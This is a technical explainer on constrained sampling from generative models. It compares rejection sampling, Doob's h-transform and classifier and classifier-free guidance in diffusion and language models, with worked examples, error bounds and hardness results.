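# Guidance heuristics versus exact conditioning for constrained generation in diffusion and language models

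## What does it mean to sample from a constrained distribution?

Constrained generation is the task of getting outputs that obey a stated rule from a generative model, a program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images or other data. For example, a software company may need a language model to write only database queries that parse, and an image service may want no nudity in its pictures. One approach is to push the model towards compliant outputs while it generates, which is usually called guidance in image models. The other is to take the model's own distribution over outputs, remove everything that breaks the rule, and sample from what remains. Both approaches raise the share of outputs that comply, but they generally do not produce the same outputs in the same proportions.

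### How the models produce a sample

A generative model defines a probability distribution p(x) over outputs x and draws each sample from it in many small steps.

An autoregressive language model builds text from left to right out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The sampler draws one token in those proportions, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the step probabilities:

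p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If a text is generated in three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. Scoring one finished text this way takes little computation, but working out what share of all possible texts has some property takes a lot, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

A diffusion model works on the whole output at once. Training takes a clean example x₀, shrinks it by a factor a and adds Gaussian noise of size σ to give x = a·x₀ + σ·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise. This happens at many noise levels, up to one where almost nothing of the original survives. The network receives only the noisy version and has to predict −z/σ. It can't be right every time, because many clean examples could have produced the same noisy one. The best prediction on average is the score, which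 is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data and points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that the score equals (a·E[x₀ | x] − x)/σ², where E[x₀ | x] is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each is given x. A step along the score therefore moves x towards that average, scaled by a.

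The sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards through the noise levels. At each step it moves a little along the score, undoes some of the shrinking, and adds a small amount of fresh noise. With an exact score, the right starting noise and infinitely fine steps, its output would follow the distribution of the training data. Real samplers have an imperfect score and a finite number of steps, so a diffusion model's distribution p(x) is the distribution of what its sampler actually outputs, errors included. Diffusion can also generate text. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) mentions two diffusion language models, Mercury and LLaDA.

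Diffusion and language models both generate samples step by step, but a constraint usually applies to the finished output. An exact step-by-step method would therefore have to reweight each step by the completion probability, the chance that the unmodified model will complete the current partial sample in a way that satisfies the constraint. This probability is usually intractable to compute.

### Hard rules and soft preferences

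Let C be the set of outputs that satisfy the constraint, and let ρ be the probability that an ordinary draw from the model lands in C. The constrained distribution is

p(x | C) = p(x)/ρ if x is in C, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model suggests one of four dinners to someone with a nut allergy. The table gives the model's own probabilities, the constrained distribution, and a softer alternative that reduces the weight of each nut dish to a sixth of its original value instead of to zero.

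| Suggestion | Model | Constrained: no nuts | Tilted: nuts get 1/6 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut satay | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lentil soup | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Omelette | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Risotto | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Here ρ is 0.4, and each permitted dish has its old probability divided by 0.4, so soup is still 3.75 times as likely as an omelette. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) makes the same point about knowledge. If a model assigns 100 times as much probability to a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to one saying Africa, and both sentences satisfy the constraint, conditioning preserves that ratio. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) points out that conditioning is the only method that keeps all these ratios.

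There is a second way to see why this distribution is the natural target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another; it is zero when they agree and grows without limit. For any distribution q that always obeys the rule, Kim and colleagues show that

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | C)) + log(1/ρ).

The last term does not depend on q. It is the smallest value the sum can take when q satisfies the constraint, and only the constrained distribution reaches it.

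The right-hand column of the table is a tilted distribution, p(x)G(x)/Z, where G is any non-negative function that expresses a preference and Z is the constant that makes the total equal one. The constrained distribution is the case where G takes only the values 0 and 1. Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) give two common choices of G in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*. In the first, G(x) is the probability of an observation y given x, so tilting is ordinary Bayesian updating, as in filling in the missing part of a photograph. In the second, G(x) = exp(λ·r(x)), where r is a reward and λ sets how strongly it counts. Lu shows that this second form gives the best tradeoff between high expected reward and a small KL divergence from the original model, with λ setting the relative weight of the two.

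A soft preference suits qualities that come in degrees and have no natural cut-off. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives the aesthetic quality of images and a desired attribute of a molecule as examples. A hard rule suits cases where a single violation is a failure. Guo and colleagues include safety-critical systems, regulated decisions, physical laws and feasibility limits among these cases. The soft version is inadequate for an allergy because, as the satay row shows, one suggestion in five still contains peanuts. Increasing the strength makes violations much rarer but never rules them out. With a reward of 1 for nut-free dishes and 0 for the rest, λ = 10 reduces satay to roughly one suggestion in 15,000.

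For graded rewards, *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) compares a tilt with a floor, a minimum reward that every image must reach. If the original model can produce images below the floor, a tilt with any finite λ still gives them some probability. Raising λ also favours the highest scorers over images that merely clear the floor, so the outputs grow more alike. A floor preserves the original model's relative probabilities among the images that reach it. For a designer who wants images that are good enough but otherwise varied, the restricted distribution is therefore a better choice than a stronger tilt.

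### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to sample from a constrained distribution is to draw a complete output from the model and run the checker, the program or classifier that decides whether the output satisfies the constraint. The sampler returns the output if it passes, and otherwise discards it and starts again from scratch. This method needs no access to the model's internals.

The outputs that come back follow p(x | C) exactly, and the proof takes a few lines. Take any permitted output x. The chance that the first round returns it is p(x). The chance that the first round fails and the second returns it is (1 − ρ)·p(x), and so on, so the total is

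p(x)·[1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + …] = p(x)/ρ.

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the constrained distribution. This holds regardless of how the model works, so rejection sampling is the reference for judging every faster method. However, it is exact only relative to the model's own distribution, including any flaws, and the checker's decisions. If the checker wrongly accepts an output, rejection sampling will return it too, at a rate proportional to its probability under the model.

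Rejection sampling is slow when ρ is small. Each draw passes with probability ρ, so the expected number of draws is 1/ρ. The dinner example needs 2.5 draws on average. At ρ = 0.001, one usable output takes an average of 1,000 complete generations. The running time also varies. About 37% of the time the first 1,000 draws all fail, and about 5% of the time the first 3,000 do. A designer can cap the number of attempts and return nothing when the cap is reached. The outputs that are returned still follow the exact conditional distribution, but some users get no answer.

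Small values of ρ are common in practice. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, for test scripts for the SQLite database, and 2 of 500 outputs (0.4%) fitted the required grammar. Kim and colleagues measured 0.23%, or about one success in 435 draws, for 30-token texts that had to contain the string "amazing", and 0.5% for stories that had to turn from a gloomy opening to a joyful last sentence. According to *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), acceptance below 1% is typical of many structured domains. Requirements on a whole set of outputs lower ρ further. If half of all images meet a quality threshold and the checker must accept or reject four at a time, because the set also has to be varied, then at most one set in sixteen passes. Zhai and colleagues note that the chance shrinks exponentially with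 the size of the set.

### Measuring the distance from the target

Faster methods usually give up some exactness, and total variation distance measures how much. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. Suppose only two answers, A and B, satisfy a constraint, and the constrained distribution gives each probability 0.5. A sampler that returns A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time is at distance 0.3, because it overstates the probability of A by 0.3 and no event has a larger error. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. It also determines how well someone can tell two samplers apart from a single output. If a fair coin decides whether the output comes from this sampler or an exact one, an observer who knows this can guess the source correctly with probability at most (1 + d)/2,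 where d is the distance, which is 65% in this example.

Total variation distance ignores how similar two different outputs are. In Lu's example, two distributions each always return a single point, and the distance between them is 1 however small the gap between the points. Two image distributions can therefore be far apart by this measure even when nobody could tell their pictures apart, because changing one pixel by one shade makes a different output. The distance is easier to take at face value for text and other discrete outputs, where it can also be large. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) reports a distance of 0.996 between the constrained distribution and the output of a standard method that blocks rule-breaking tokens one step at a time.

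### Three different promises

A validity guarantee means that every output returned satisfies the constraint as written. A distributional guarantee means that outputs follow the constrained or tilted distribution. Sampling cannot determine whether the constraint itself is adequate, meaning that it captures the harm or defect its author had in mind.

A sampler that answered every dinner request from the allergic user with "risotto" would never break the rule. But the constrained distribution gives risotto a probability of 0.05, so the sampler would be at total variation distance 0.95 from it. Kim and colleagues note at the start of their formal treatment that a model that can produce only one permitted sequence satisfies the constraint trivially, so they also require the model's distribution to change as little as possible.

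A sampler that matches the constrained distribution exactly never breaks the rule, because that distribution gives forbidden outputs no probability. A sampler that only approximates it, to within distance 0.01, may still break the rule in up to 1% of its outputs, which could be too many if the rule excludes an allergen. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on further examples, can't rule out violations either. Kim and colleagues observe that it never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so every output that was possible before remains possible.

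Distributional guarantees also differ in strength. Rejection sampling is exact from the first output. Some other methods have a stated bound on their error, and others become exact only as computation grows without limit. This last guarantee may not help a user with limited computation. Parys and colleagues object that such methods have no principled stopping rule and that their early samples can be arbitrarily biased. More computation does not always remove all the error, either. Strasman and colleagues study samplers that run M weighted partial samples in parallel, and they split the error into two parts. One part shrinks like 1/√M, so quadrupling the computation halves it. The other comes from the imperfect score, the finite number of steps and the approximate steering, and it remains however large M is.

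To see how adequacy can fail, suppose the checker rejects any recipe that contains the letters "nut". It will accept marzipan, which is made of almonds, and reject butternut squash. Rejection sampling with this checker fully keeps the other two promises, but it can still return a recipe that is dangerous for a user with a nut allergy. Formal rules can also miss part of what the user needs. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantee for generated programs to what the decoder can emit, and does not guarantee that a program is semantically correct. When the checker is a trained classifier, its mistakes become part of the constraint.

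### When the proportions matter

A validity guarantee is enough for some purposes, but others depend on the proportions in which valid outputs appear. In program fuzzing, engineers feed software large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. An invalid input is useless because the program rejects it at once, but a thousand valid inputs that exercise the same path through the code are hardly better. Searching for new molecules and choosing among several images for a poster also require variety. Zhai and colleagues show an example, chosen for illustration, in which a reward-steering method returned four nearly identical pictures of two colliding viruses.

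Proportions matter in another way when somebody reads the samples as evidence. Guo and colleagues have stress tests in mind, such as a bank that generates only market crashes in order to see what else goes wrong in one. A sampler that returns only the milder crashes satisfies the constraint every time and gives the bank a false estimate of its losses. (Correct proportions are still only as good as the model's own view of crashes.)

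For a safety rule on a general assistant, the strongest reason to use exact conditioning is probably that it barely affects harmless requests. The total variation distance between a model and its constrained version is exactly 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability that the model's answer satisfies the rule. If 99.9% of the model's answers to a harmless request would pass, exact conditioning cannot change the probability of any event by more than 0.001. A method that guarantees only that answers satisfy the rule has no such limit, and may make every answer to that request shorter, blander or less accurate without breaking the rule.

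Sampling from the constrained distribution is sometimes not worth the effort. A service that replaces each failed answer with a fixed refusal is at distance 1 − ρ from that distribution (if the model itself almost never writes that refusal), but this may be what its operator wants for dangerous requests. Someone who needs a single working database query has no direct interest in how often the sampler would have written a different one. Distortion can still do harm here, since Parys and colleagues found that samples faithful to the model's distribution gave more accurate database queries. A designer who thinks the model's proportions are themselves bad, for instance because its permitted answers lean towards a stereotype, should choose a different target.

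## What would an exact steering term be, and can it be computed?

Exact step-by-step sampling requires the completion probability h, the chance that a partial sample will end up valid. Given h, Bayes' theorem determines how each step must change. The resulting rule, called Doob's h-transform, covers both text and diffusion models. The rule is easy to apply once h is known, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can compute h quickly for every problem.

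### Conditioning one token at a time

Let u be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and h(u) the completion probability of u. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of v given that the finished text will satisfy the constraint is

p(v | u, C) = p(v | u) · h(uv) / h(u).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves this for language models whose output must fit a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. A token gains probability if it raises the chance of success, loses probability if it lowers that chance, and gets zero probability if it makes success impossible. The new probabilities add up to one without rescaling, because h(u) is the average of h(uv) over the next token v, weighted by the model's original probabilities.

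When we multiply these step probabilities over a whole text x, each intermediate value of h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave p(x)·h(x)/h(empty text). For a finished text, h is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. For the empty text, h is ρ. Every valid text therefore has probability p(x)/ρ, the same as under rejection sampling, but no drafts are discarded. The formula also works for a soft preference G if h is the expected value of G on the finished text.

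The quantity has several names in work on text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues call it "expected future grammaticality", a term from Park and colleagues' *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* calls it "future validity".

### A five-bit example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case adapted from Park and colleagues. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1. That makes 17 valid strings, and the constrained distribution gives each a probability of 1/17.

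Now take a sampler that blocks a bit only when no valid string could follow. It allows either first bit, so it starts with 0 half the time. After a 0 it has to keep writing zeros, so it returns 00000 with probability 1/2.

| Output | Model | Ignoring the future | Weighted by h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 other strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

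In the middle column, only 00000 has more probability than it does in the target, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2 − 1/17 = 15/34, or about 0.44.

The h-transform corrects this at the first bit. After a 0, one of the 16 possible endings is valid, so h(0) = 1/16. After a 1 they all are, so h(1) = 1. Before the first bit, h is 17/32. The new probability of starting with 0 is

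1/2 × 1/16 ÷ 17/32 = 1/17,

and the probability of starting with 1 is 16/17. After a 1, h stays at 1 and the other four bits remain fair coin flips, which gives each string 16/17 × 1/16 = 1/17. After a 0, the formula gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 ÷ 1/16 = 1, and so on to the end.

In this example h only counts valid endings, because the model is uniform. In general h also depends on how likely the model is to produce each valid ending. Alpay and Senturk give a case with two valid outputs, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then stops correctly in 10% of those cases. It starts with "b" 40% of the time but completes "ba" in only 1% of those cases. Each first letter leads to exactly one valid output, yet exact conditioning cuts the probability of starting with "b" from 0.4 to about 0.06. Alpay and Senturk also prove that ignoring h at a given step is harmless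 only if h is the same for every permitted token.

### The steering term in a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, the partial sample is a noisy point x, and time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to T (the finished output). Over a short interval δ, the unmodified sampler moves x by b·δ on average, where b is the drift, and adds Gaussian noise with variance g²·δ. The completion probability is a function h(t, x).

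Bayes' theorem again multiplies the probability of moving from x to a nearby point x′ by h(t + δ, x′)/h(t, x). Over such a short distance log h is close to a straight line with slope ∇ log h, so this factor is close to an exponential function of x′. Multiplying a Gaussian by such an exponential leaves its width alone and shifts its mean by the variance times the slope, here g²·δ·∇ log h. The conditioned sampler therefore adds the same noise as before and has the drift

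b(t, x) + g(t)² · ∇ log h(t, x).

The original drift already contains g² times the score, so exact conditioning amounts to replacing the score with the score plus ∇ log h. The pretrained network does not change. (Classifier guidance, a common steering method, puts a trained classifier's estimate in the place of h.)

Suppose a one-dimensional sampler will only add noise from now on, with total standard deviation s, and its final value must be positive. At x = 2s, where the sample will probably succeed anyway, the slope of log h is about 0.06/s. It rises to 0.8/s at x = 0 and 2.4/s at x = −2s, so the push gets stronger as success becomes less likely. As the remaining noise runs out, the push on a sample that is still negative grows without limit, which keeps the exact process from ending at a negative value.

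Guo and colleagues prove that this process ends exactly in the constrained distribution if its starting distribution is weighted by h(0, x)/ρ. The weight is needed because some starting noise is more likely than other noise to lead to a valid output. Their practical algorithms skip the weight and start from ordinary noise. This introduces little error if the starting noise and the finished sample are almost independent, since h(0, x) is then close to ρ everywhere.

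### Learning h from the model's own samples

Guo and colleagues estimate h by regression. They run the pretrained model many times, record each trajectory from noise to finished output, and label the whole trajectory 1 if the output is in the permitted set and 0 otherwise. They then train a second network with squared error to predict the label from the time and the noisy sample. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average label among trajectories that pass through that sample at that time, which is h. They call the loss the martingale loss because h(t, x) is a martingale along the model's trajectories, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value.

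Once trained, the sampler produces each conditional sample in a single run, unlike rejection sampling. But training is still harder when the event is rare. If ρ is 0.001, only one trajectory in a thousand has the label 1, so the network needs a great many trajectories to learn where successes come from. The method mostly replaces the extra computation for each sample with training done once per constraint.

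A second difficulty is that the sampler needs the gradient of log h, and an accurate estimate of h can have an inaccurate gradient. Suppose the estimate equals h + 0.001·sin(1000x). It is never off by more than 0.001, but its slope can be off by 1. The gradient of log h is ∇h/h, so where h is 0.01 the steering term can be off by 100.

Their second method therefore trains another network to estimate ∇h directly, using a "covariation loss". Over a short step, the change in h is roughly ∇h times the change in x, so averaging the product of the two changes and dividing by the variance of the step recovers ∇h. The true h is unknown, so the method uses the learned h in these products. With infinitely short steps, it would recover the gradient of the learned h, including its ripples. With finite steps, it averages the gradient over nearby points, which smooths out fine ripples and probably accounts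 for much of the improvement.

Guo and colleagues bound the total variation distance between their sampler's output and real data that satisfy the constraint by a sum of two parts. The first is the pretrained model's own distance from the real data, multiplied by 3/(2ρ). If that distance is 0.001 and ρ is 0.01, this part is 0.15. It matters if the goal is to match real data, such as realistic market crashes, rather than the model's own constrained distribution. The second part comes from the steering term and grows in proportion to the largest error in ∇ log h.

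The steering part makes the strong assumption that the error in ∇ log h stays below a fixed limit everywhere and until the last moment. Under a hard rule, the true term grows without limit just outside the permitted set, while a network's estimate normally stays finite. The proof also requires the network to be accurate along trajectories that succeed, but the network learns from the pretrained model's trajectories, most of which fail when ρ is small. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and conjectures that a sufficiently flexible network would be accurate at every point. The derivation also compares two processes with the same starting distribution, so it leaves out the error from skipping the weight on the starting noise.

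In the simplest test, the data were Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the samples had to exceed 3. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target was 0.069 with the martingale loss and 0.044 with the covariation loss. Both gaps are small, but far too large to be due to chance. In two dimensions, the covariation loss did much better than the martingale loss. Its Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the target, was 0.08, compared with 0.35 for the martingale loss.

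A more realistic test used a diffusion model of daily returns for Apple, Amazon, Tesla and JPMorgan shares. The condition was that Tesla's cumulative log return over ten days be below −5%. The table compares steered samples with samples from the pretrained model that met the condition, using the last five days' returns on an equally weighted portfolio. The scale multiplies the steering term and equals 1 in the exact theory.

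| Samples | Mean return | Worst 5% fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, condition met | −2.21% | −8.71% |
| Martingale loss, scale 1 | −0.01% | −7.22% |
| Martingale loss, scale 5 | −1.34% | −9.38% |
| Covariation loss, scale 1 | −0.36% | −7.59% |
| Covariation loss, scale 2 | −1.13% | −8.49% |

At the theoretically correct scale, both methods missed most of the shift in the mean. Guo and colleagues chose scales of 5 and 2 to get closer, which brought the tail near the target but recovered only a little over half of the mean loss. A learned term that must be multiplied by 5 is a poor estimate of ∇ log h. The tests also provide little evidence about rare events, the method's main purpose. In 600 trading days of later market data, 203 windows met the Tesla condition, and rejection sampling would have taken little compute for the Gaussian tests too.

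The paper's title refers to hard constraints, and its abstract describes events that samples must satisfy "with probability one". That guarantee holds for the exact h in continuous time, but in a test on exponentially distributed data that had to exceed 1, about 9% of the guided samples fell below 1, compared with 63% without conditioning. Guo and colleagues present this soft enforcement as an advantage because it keeps the samples varied. In their hospital simulation, which used a scale of about 12, queues also grew more slowly with guided samples than with exactly conditioned ones, so a stress test using guided samples would underestimate the stress. A user who needs every sample to be valid must also run the checker on the finished samples.

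Regression on finished outputs works for text too. Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar, label each by whether it parses, and fit a small model that predicts the label from the grammar checker's internal state and the candidate token. On average, the resulting KL divergence from the constrained distribution was four to five times smaller than with local masking, which blocks rule-breaking tokens but ignores h. Their sampler keeps the mask, so a wrong estimate of h changes how often each output appears but cannot let through a forbidden token. Diffusion samplers have no equivalent mask, because almost any noisy point could still become a valid output.

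Small values of h are difficult for text as well. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* bounds the error for a single token. If the estimates of h are all within δ of the truth, and the average of h over the permitted tokens is m, the error in total variation is at most δ/(m − δ). With δ = 0.005, the bound is about 0.01 when m = 0.5, but it is 1 when m = 0.01, which guarantees nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1.

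### Why no fast method works for every problem

A better learning method cannot remove this difficulty in general. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) study a common form of conditioning, in which the user has a noisy measurement of part of an image, or of some linear combination of its pixels, and wants samples of the whole image that fit it. They prove that if one-way functions exist, there are diffusion models for which ordinary sampling is fast but every algorithm for this conditional problem takes superpolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

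The proof uses a one-way function f and a model that generates pairs (s, f(s)) for random strings s. Generating a pair is easy because the model only has to choose s and compute f(s). But if the user fixes the second half to some value z and asks for a matching sample, the first half of that sample is a string s with f(s) = z. A fast conditional sampler would therefore invert f.

The harder part is to show that a diffusion model can represent such a distribution, since otherwise the difficulty might lie in computing the score. Gupta and colleagues encode each bit of f(s) by placing a coordinate on one of two fine, interleaved grids. The grids blur together at high noise, which makes the score simple, while at low noise the nearest grid points reveal the bits. They show that a network of moderate size can compute an accurate score at every noise level, so conditioning is the only hard step.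 A fast and accurate way to compute ∇ log h for every such model would therefore break the one-way function.

They also prove a stronger result under a stronger assumption. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, conditioning on m measurements takes time exponential in m. Rejection sampling is also exponential in m, with an exponent larger only by a factor of about log log d, where d is the dimension of the data. So in the worst case, no method improves much on rejection sampling, including sequential Monte Carlo, which would need exponentially many particles.

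For text, the grammar alone can make h hard to compute. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proves that computing h exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets and program code. #P is a class of counting problems, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP. The result holds even for a unigram model, which draws every token independently from the same distribution.

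In the five-bit example, h(0) = 1/16 and h(1) = 16/16, and multiplying their sum by 16 gives 17, the number of valid strings. In the same way, computing h for each first symbol under a uniform model lets us count the strings of a given length that a grammar allows, which is a #P-complete problem.

Finding even one valid output is hard in the one-way function example. With a context-free grammar, valid strings are easy to write, and the only hard part is sampling them with the right probabilities.

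### What the worst case leaves open

Both proofs show only that no fast method works on every input, so a particular model and rule may still be easy. The grammar result is also limited to exact values of h, and its difficulty comes from ambiguous grammars, which can derive the same string in several ways. For an unambiguous grammar and a unigram model, standard dynamic programming computes h quickly. The counting result comes from a 1997 paper by Gore, Jerrum and colleagues, which also gives an algorithm for sampling strings from a context-free language in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial.

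Exact conditioning is easiest when the model already satisfies the constraint fairly often, as with a safety rule that it breaks once in a hundred answers. Rejection sampling then needs few attempts, however complicated the rule is. The hard examples of Gupta and colleagues all rely on values of ρ that shrink exponentially. Trial completions can also estimate h when it is not too small. In a test on a toy model and short bracket strings, eight trials per candidate token cut the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but required about 86 model evaluations per token.

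h can also be computed exactly when the valid outputs are few enough to list. A program can score each one with the model and add up the probabilities of those that share a prefix. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* reports doing this with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings. Correcting each token by the exact h reduced distances of between 0.17 and 0.68 to zero, up to rounding. For larger sets, dynamic programming works if the rule and the model's probabilities both depend on only a limited summary of the text. Regular languages and brackets of bounded depth are rules of this kind. A neural language model's probabilities, however, depend on everything written so far, so methods that use automata with real models usually have to approximate h.

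Among continuous distributions, conditioning is best understood for those that are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere, as it does for a Gaussian. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, prove that conditioning such a distribution on a noisy linear measurement takes polynomial time if the score is accurate enough. The distribution of images as a whole is not log-concave, so the paper extends the result to distributions that are nearly log-concave around each typical sample, provided that the user also has a rough estimate of the answer. In medical imaging, this estimate could come from an older reconstruction method. A rough estimate even solves a simplified version of the one-way function example, because it identifies the right pair (s, f(s)) and leaves a single Gaussian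 to sample from. Xun and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may lie entirely in finding the right region. Many safety rules provide no such estimate. For example, "no nudity" does not single out any region of the space of images.

Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) give a polynomial-time method whose output distribution meets two weaker conditions at once. It is close in KL divergence to the conditional distribution for a slightly blurred version of the model, which keeps the proportions between distant groups of outputs roughly right. It is also close to the true conditional distribution in Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the log-densities and so measures how well the shape matches within each group. Their proof requires a smooth, convex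 penalty for disagreeing with the measurement, so it does not cover a hard rule, which jumps from allowed to forbidden.

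## What distribution does guidance sample from in a diffusion model?

Guidance steers a diffusion model with an approximation to the exact term ∇ log h, and users normally multiply this approximation by a number greater than one. With an exact classifier and a multiplier of one, guidance samples the conditional distribution. Several papers since 2024 prove that with a larger multiplier, guidance generally does not sample the tilted distribution that gives the condition more weight, contrary to a common assumption. Some of them also derive the distribution it does sample in cases simple enough to solve.

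### The two formulas

Suppose every clean image x₀ has a label y, such as "dog" or "passes the checker". Let p_t(y | x) be the probability that a noisy image x, at noise level t, came from a clean image with that label. Classifier guidance replaces the score with

∇ log p_t(x) + γ · ∇ log p_t(y | x),

where γ is the guidance strength. A separate classifier estimates p_t(y | x), and its developers have to train it on noisy images at every noise level.

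Classifier-free guidance gets the same term without a classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network that usually sees the label but sometimes sees a blank token instead, so it learns both the conditional score ∇ log p_t(x | y) and the unconditional score ∇ log p_t(x). By Bayes' theorem, the difference between these scores is ∇ log p_t(y | x). The formula becomes

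γ · ∇ log p_t(x | y) + (1 − γ) · ∇ log p_t(x).

In text-to-image models, the prompt plays the part of the label. (A negative prompt puts a description of unwanted content in place of the blank token.)

At γ = 1, the classifier's probability p_t(y | x) equals the completion probability h, so guidance is Doob's h-transform and its final samples follow the conditional distribution. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) writes out this case.

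However, *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, reports that samples at γ = 1 often match the prompt poorly. Most practitioners therefore use a larger γ. The usual justification is that they are then sampling from the tilted distribution p(x)·p(y | x)^γ/Z, which favours images that clearly match the label.

### Tilting and adding noise do not commute

A diffusion sampler for the tilted distribution would need the score of the distribution obtained by tilting the clean data distribution and then adding noise, whereas guidance tilts the distribution after noise has been added.

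*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the difference between the correct weight for a noisy image x and the weight guidance uses. The correct weight is the average of p(y | x₀)^γ over all the clean images x₀ that could have produced x. Guidance averages p(y | x₀) first and then raises the average to the power γ. For γ > 1, guidance's weight is smaller than the correct one whenever the possible clean images differ in how well they fit the label.

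Under a hard rule, each clean image is either valid or not, so p(y | x₀) is 0 or 1, and raising it to the power γ changes nothing. The correct weight for a noisy image is therefore h, its chance of ending up valid, at every guidance strength γ, but guidance uses h^γ. Suppose one noisy image has a 90% chance of ending up valid and another has a 50% chance. Exact conditioning weights the first 1.8 times as heavily as the second, while guidance at γ = 5 weights it 1.8⁵, or about 19, times as heavily. Guidance therefore steers away from noisy images whose outcome is still uncertain, even when half of them would have ended up valid.

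Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, identify the missing term as γ − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence. Here the divergence measures how much the label changes the set of plausible clean images behind x. The term pushes samples apart, so leaving it out reduces variety. It vanishes as the noise goes to zero, so omitting it does most of its harm at medium and high noise.

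The guided scores may not correspond to any data distribution. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1, the observation adds noise of variance 1, and γ = 3. The tilted distribution has variance 0.25, so adding noise of variance 1 should give a variance of 1.25, but the guided score at that noise level is that of a Gaussian with variance 1. One remedy is to draw a first sample with little or no guidance, then repeatedly add a little noise and remove it with strong guidance. Strong guidance is then used only at low noise levels, where it is nearly correct. Particle methods instead correct the error by weighting samples.

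### Two classes that do not overlap

In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which raising the guidance strength γ above 1 should have no effect. Half of the data lie in the interval [α₁, α₂] and half in its mirror image, [−α₂, −α₁]. A clean point's position determines its class, so the tilted distribution for the positive class is the same at every strength. Guided samples still concentrate towards α₂, the edge farthest from the other class.

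This happens because noise makes the classes overlap. While they overlap, moving right makes the positive label more likely, so guidance pushes the sample right. The push fades once the label is nearly certain, but by then the sample is far to the right even for its own class. In one dimension, the deterministic sampler then preserves the sample's rank within its class, so a point at the 99th percentile of the noised class ends at about the 99th percentile of the clean class.

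Let w = γ − 1. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, once w is large enough, the final sample lies within a relative distance of order 1/√(ln w) of α₂, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in w. The theorem assumes perfect scores, so better training would not prevent this. But 1/√(ln w) shrinks slowly, from 0.66 at w = 10 to 0.38 at w = 1,000, and the theorem does not specify the constants, so it establishes the direction of the error more clearly than its size at ordinary guidance strengths.

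A second theorem covers two overlapping Gaussian classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. Here the sampler is simple enough to follow by hand. Let a be the factor by which noising has shrunk the data, which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The guided deterministic sampler for the positive class obeys

dx/da = 1 + w · (1 − tanh(a·x)).

With w = 100, a sample that starts at x = 0 first moves right at a rate of about 100. It slows down only when a·x reaches about 1, and it ends near 10. By the theorem, the final value is at least √w, again with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. The tilted distribution at this strength peaks at only about 2.5, so guidance far overshoots its supposed target.

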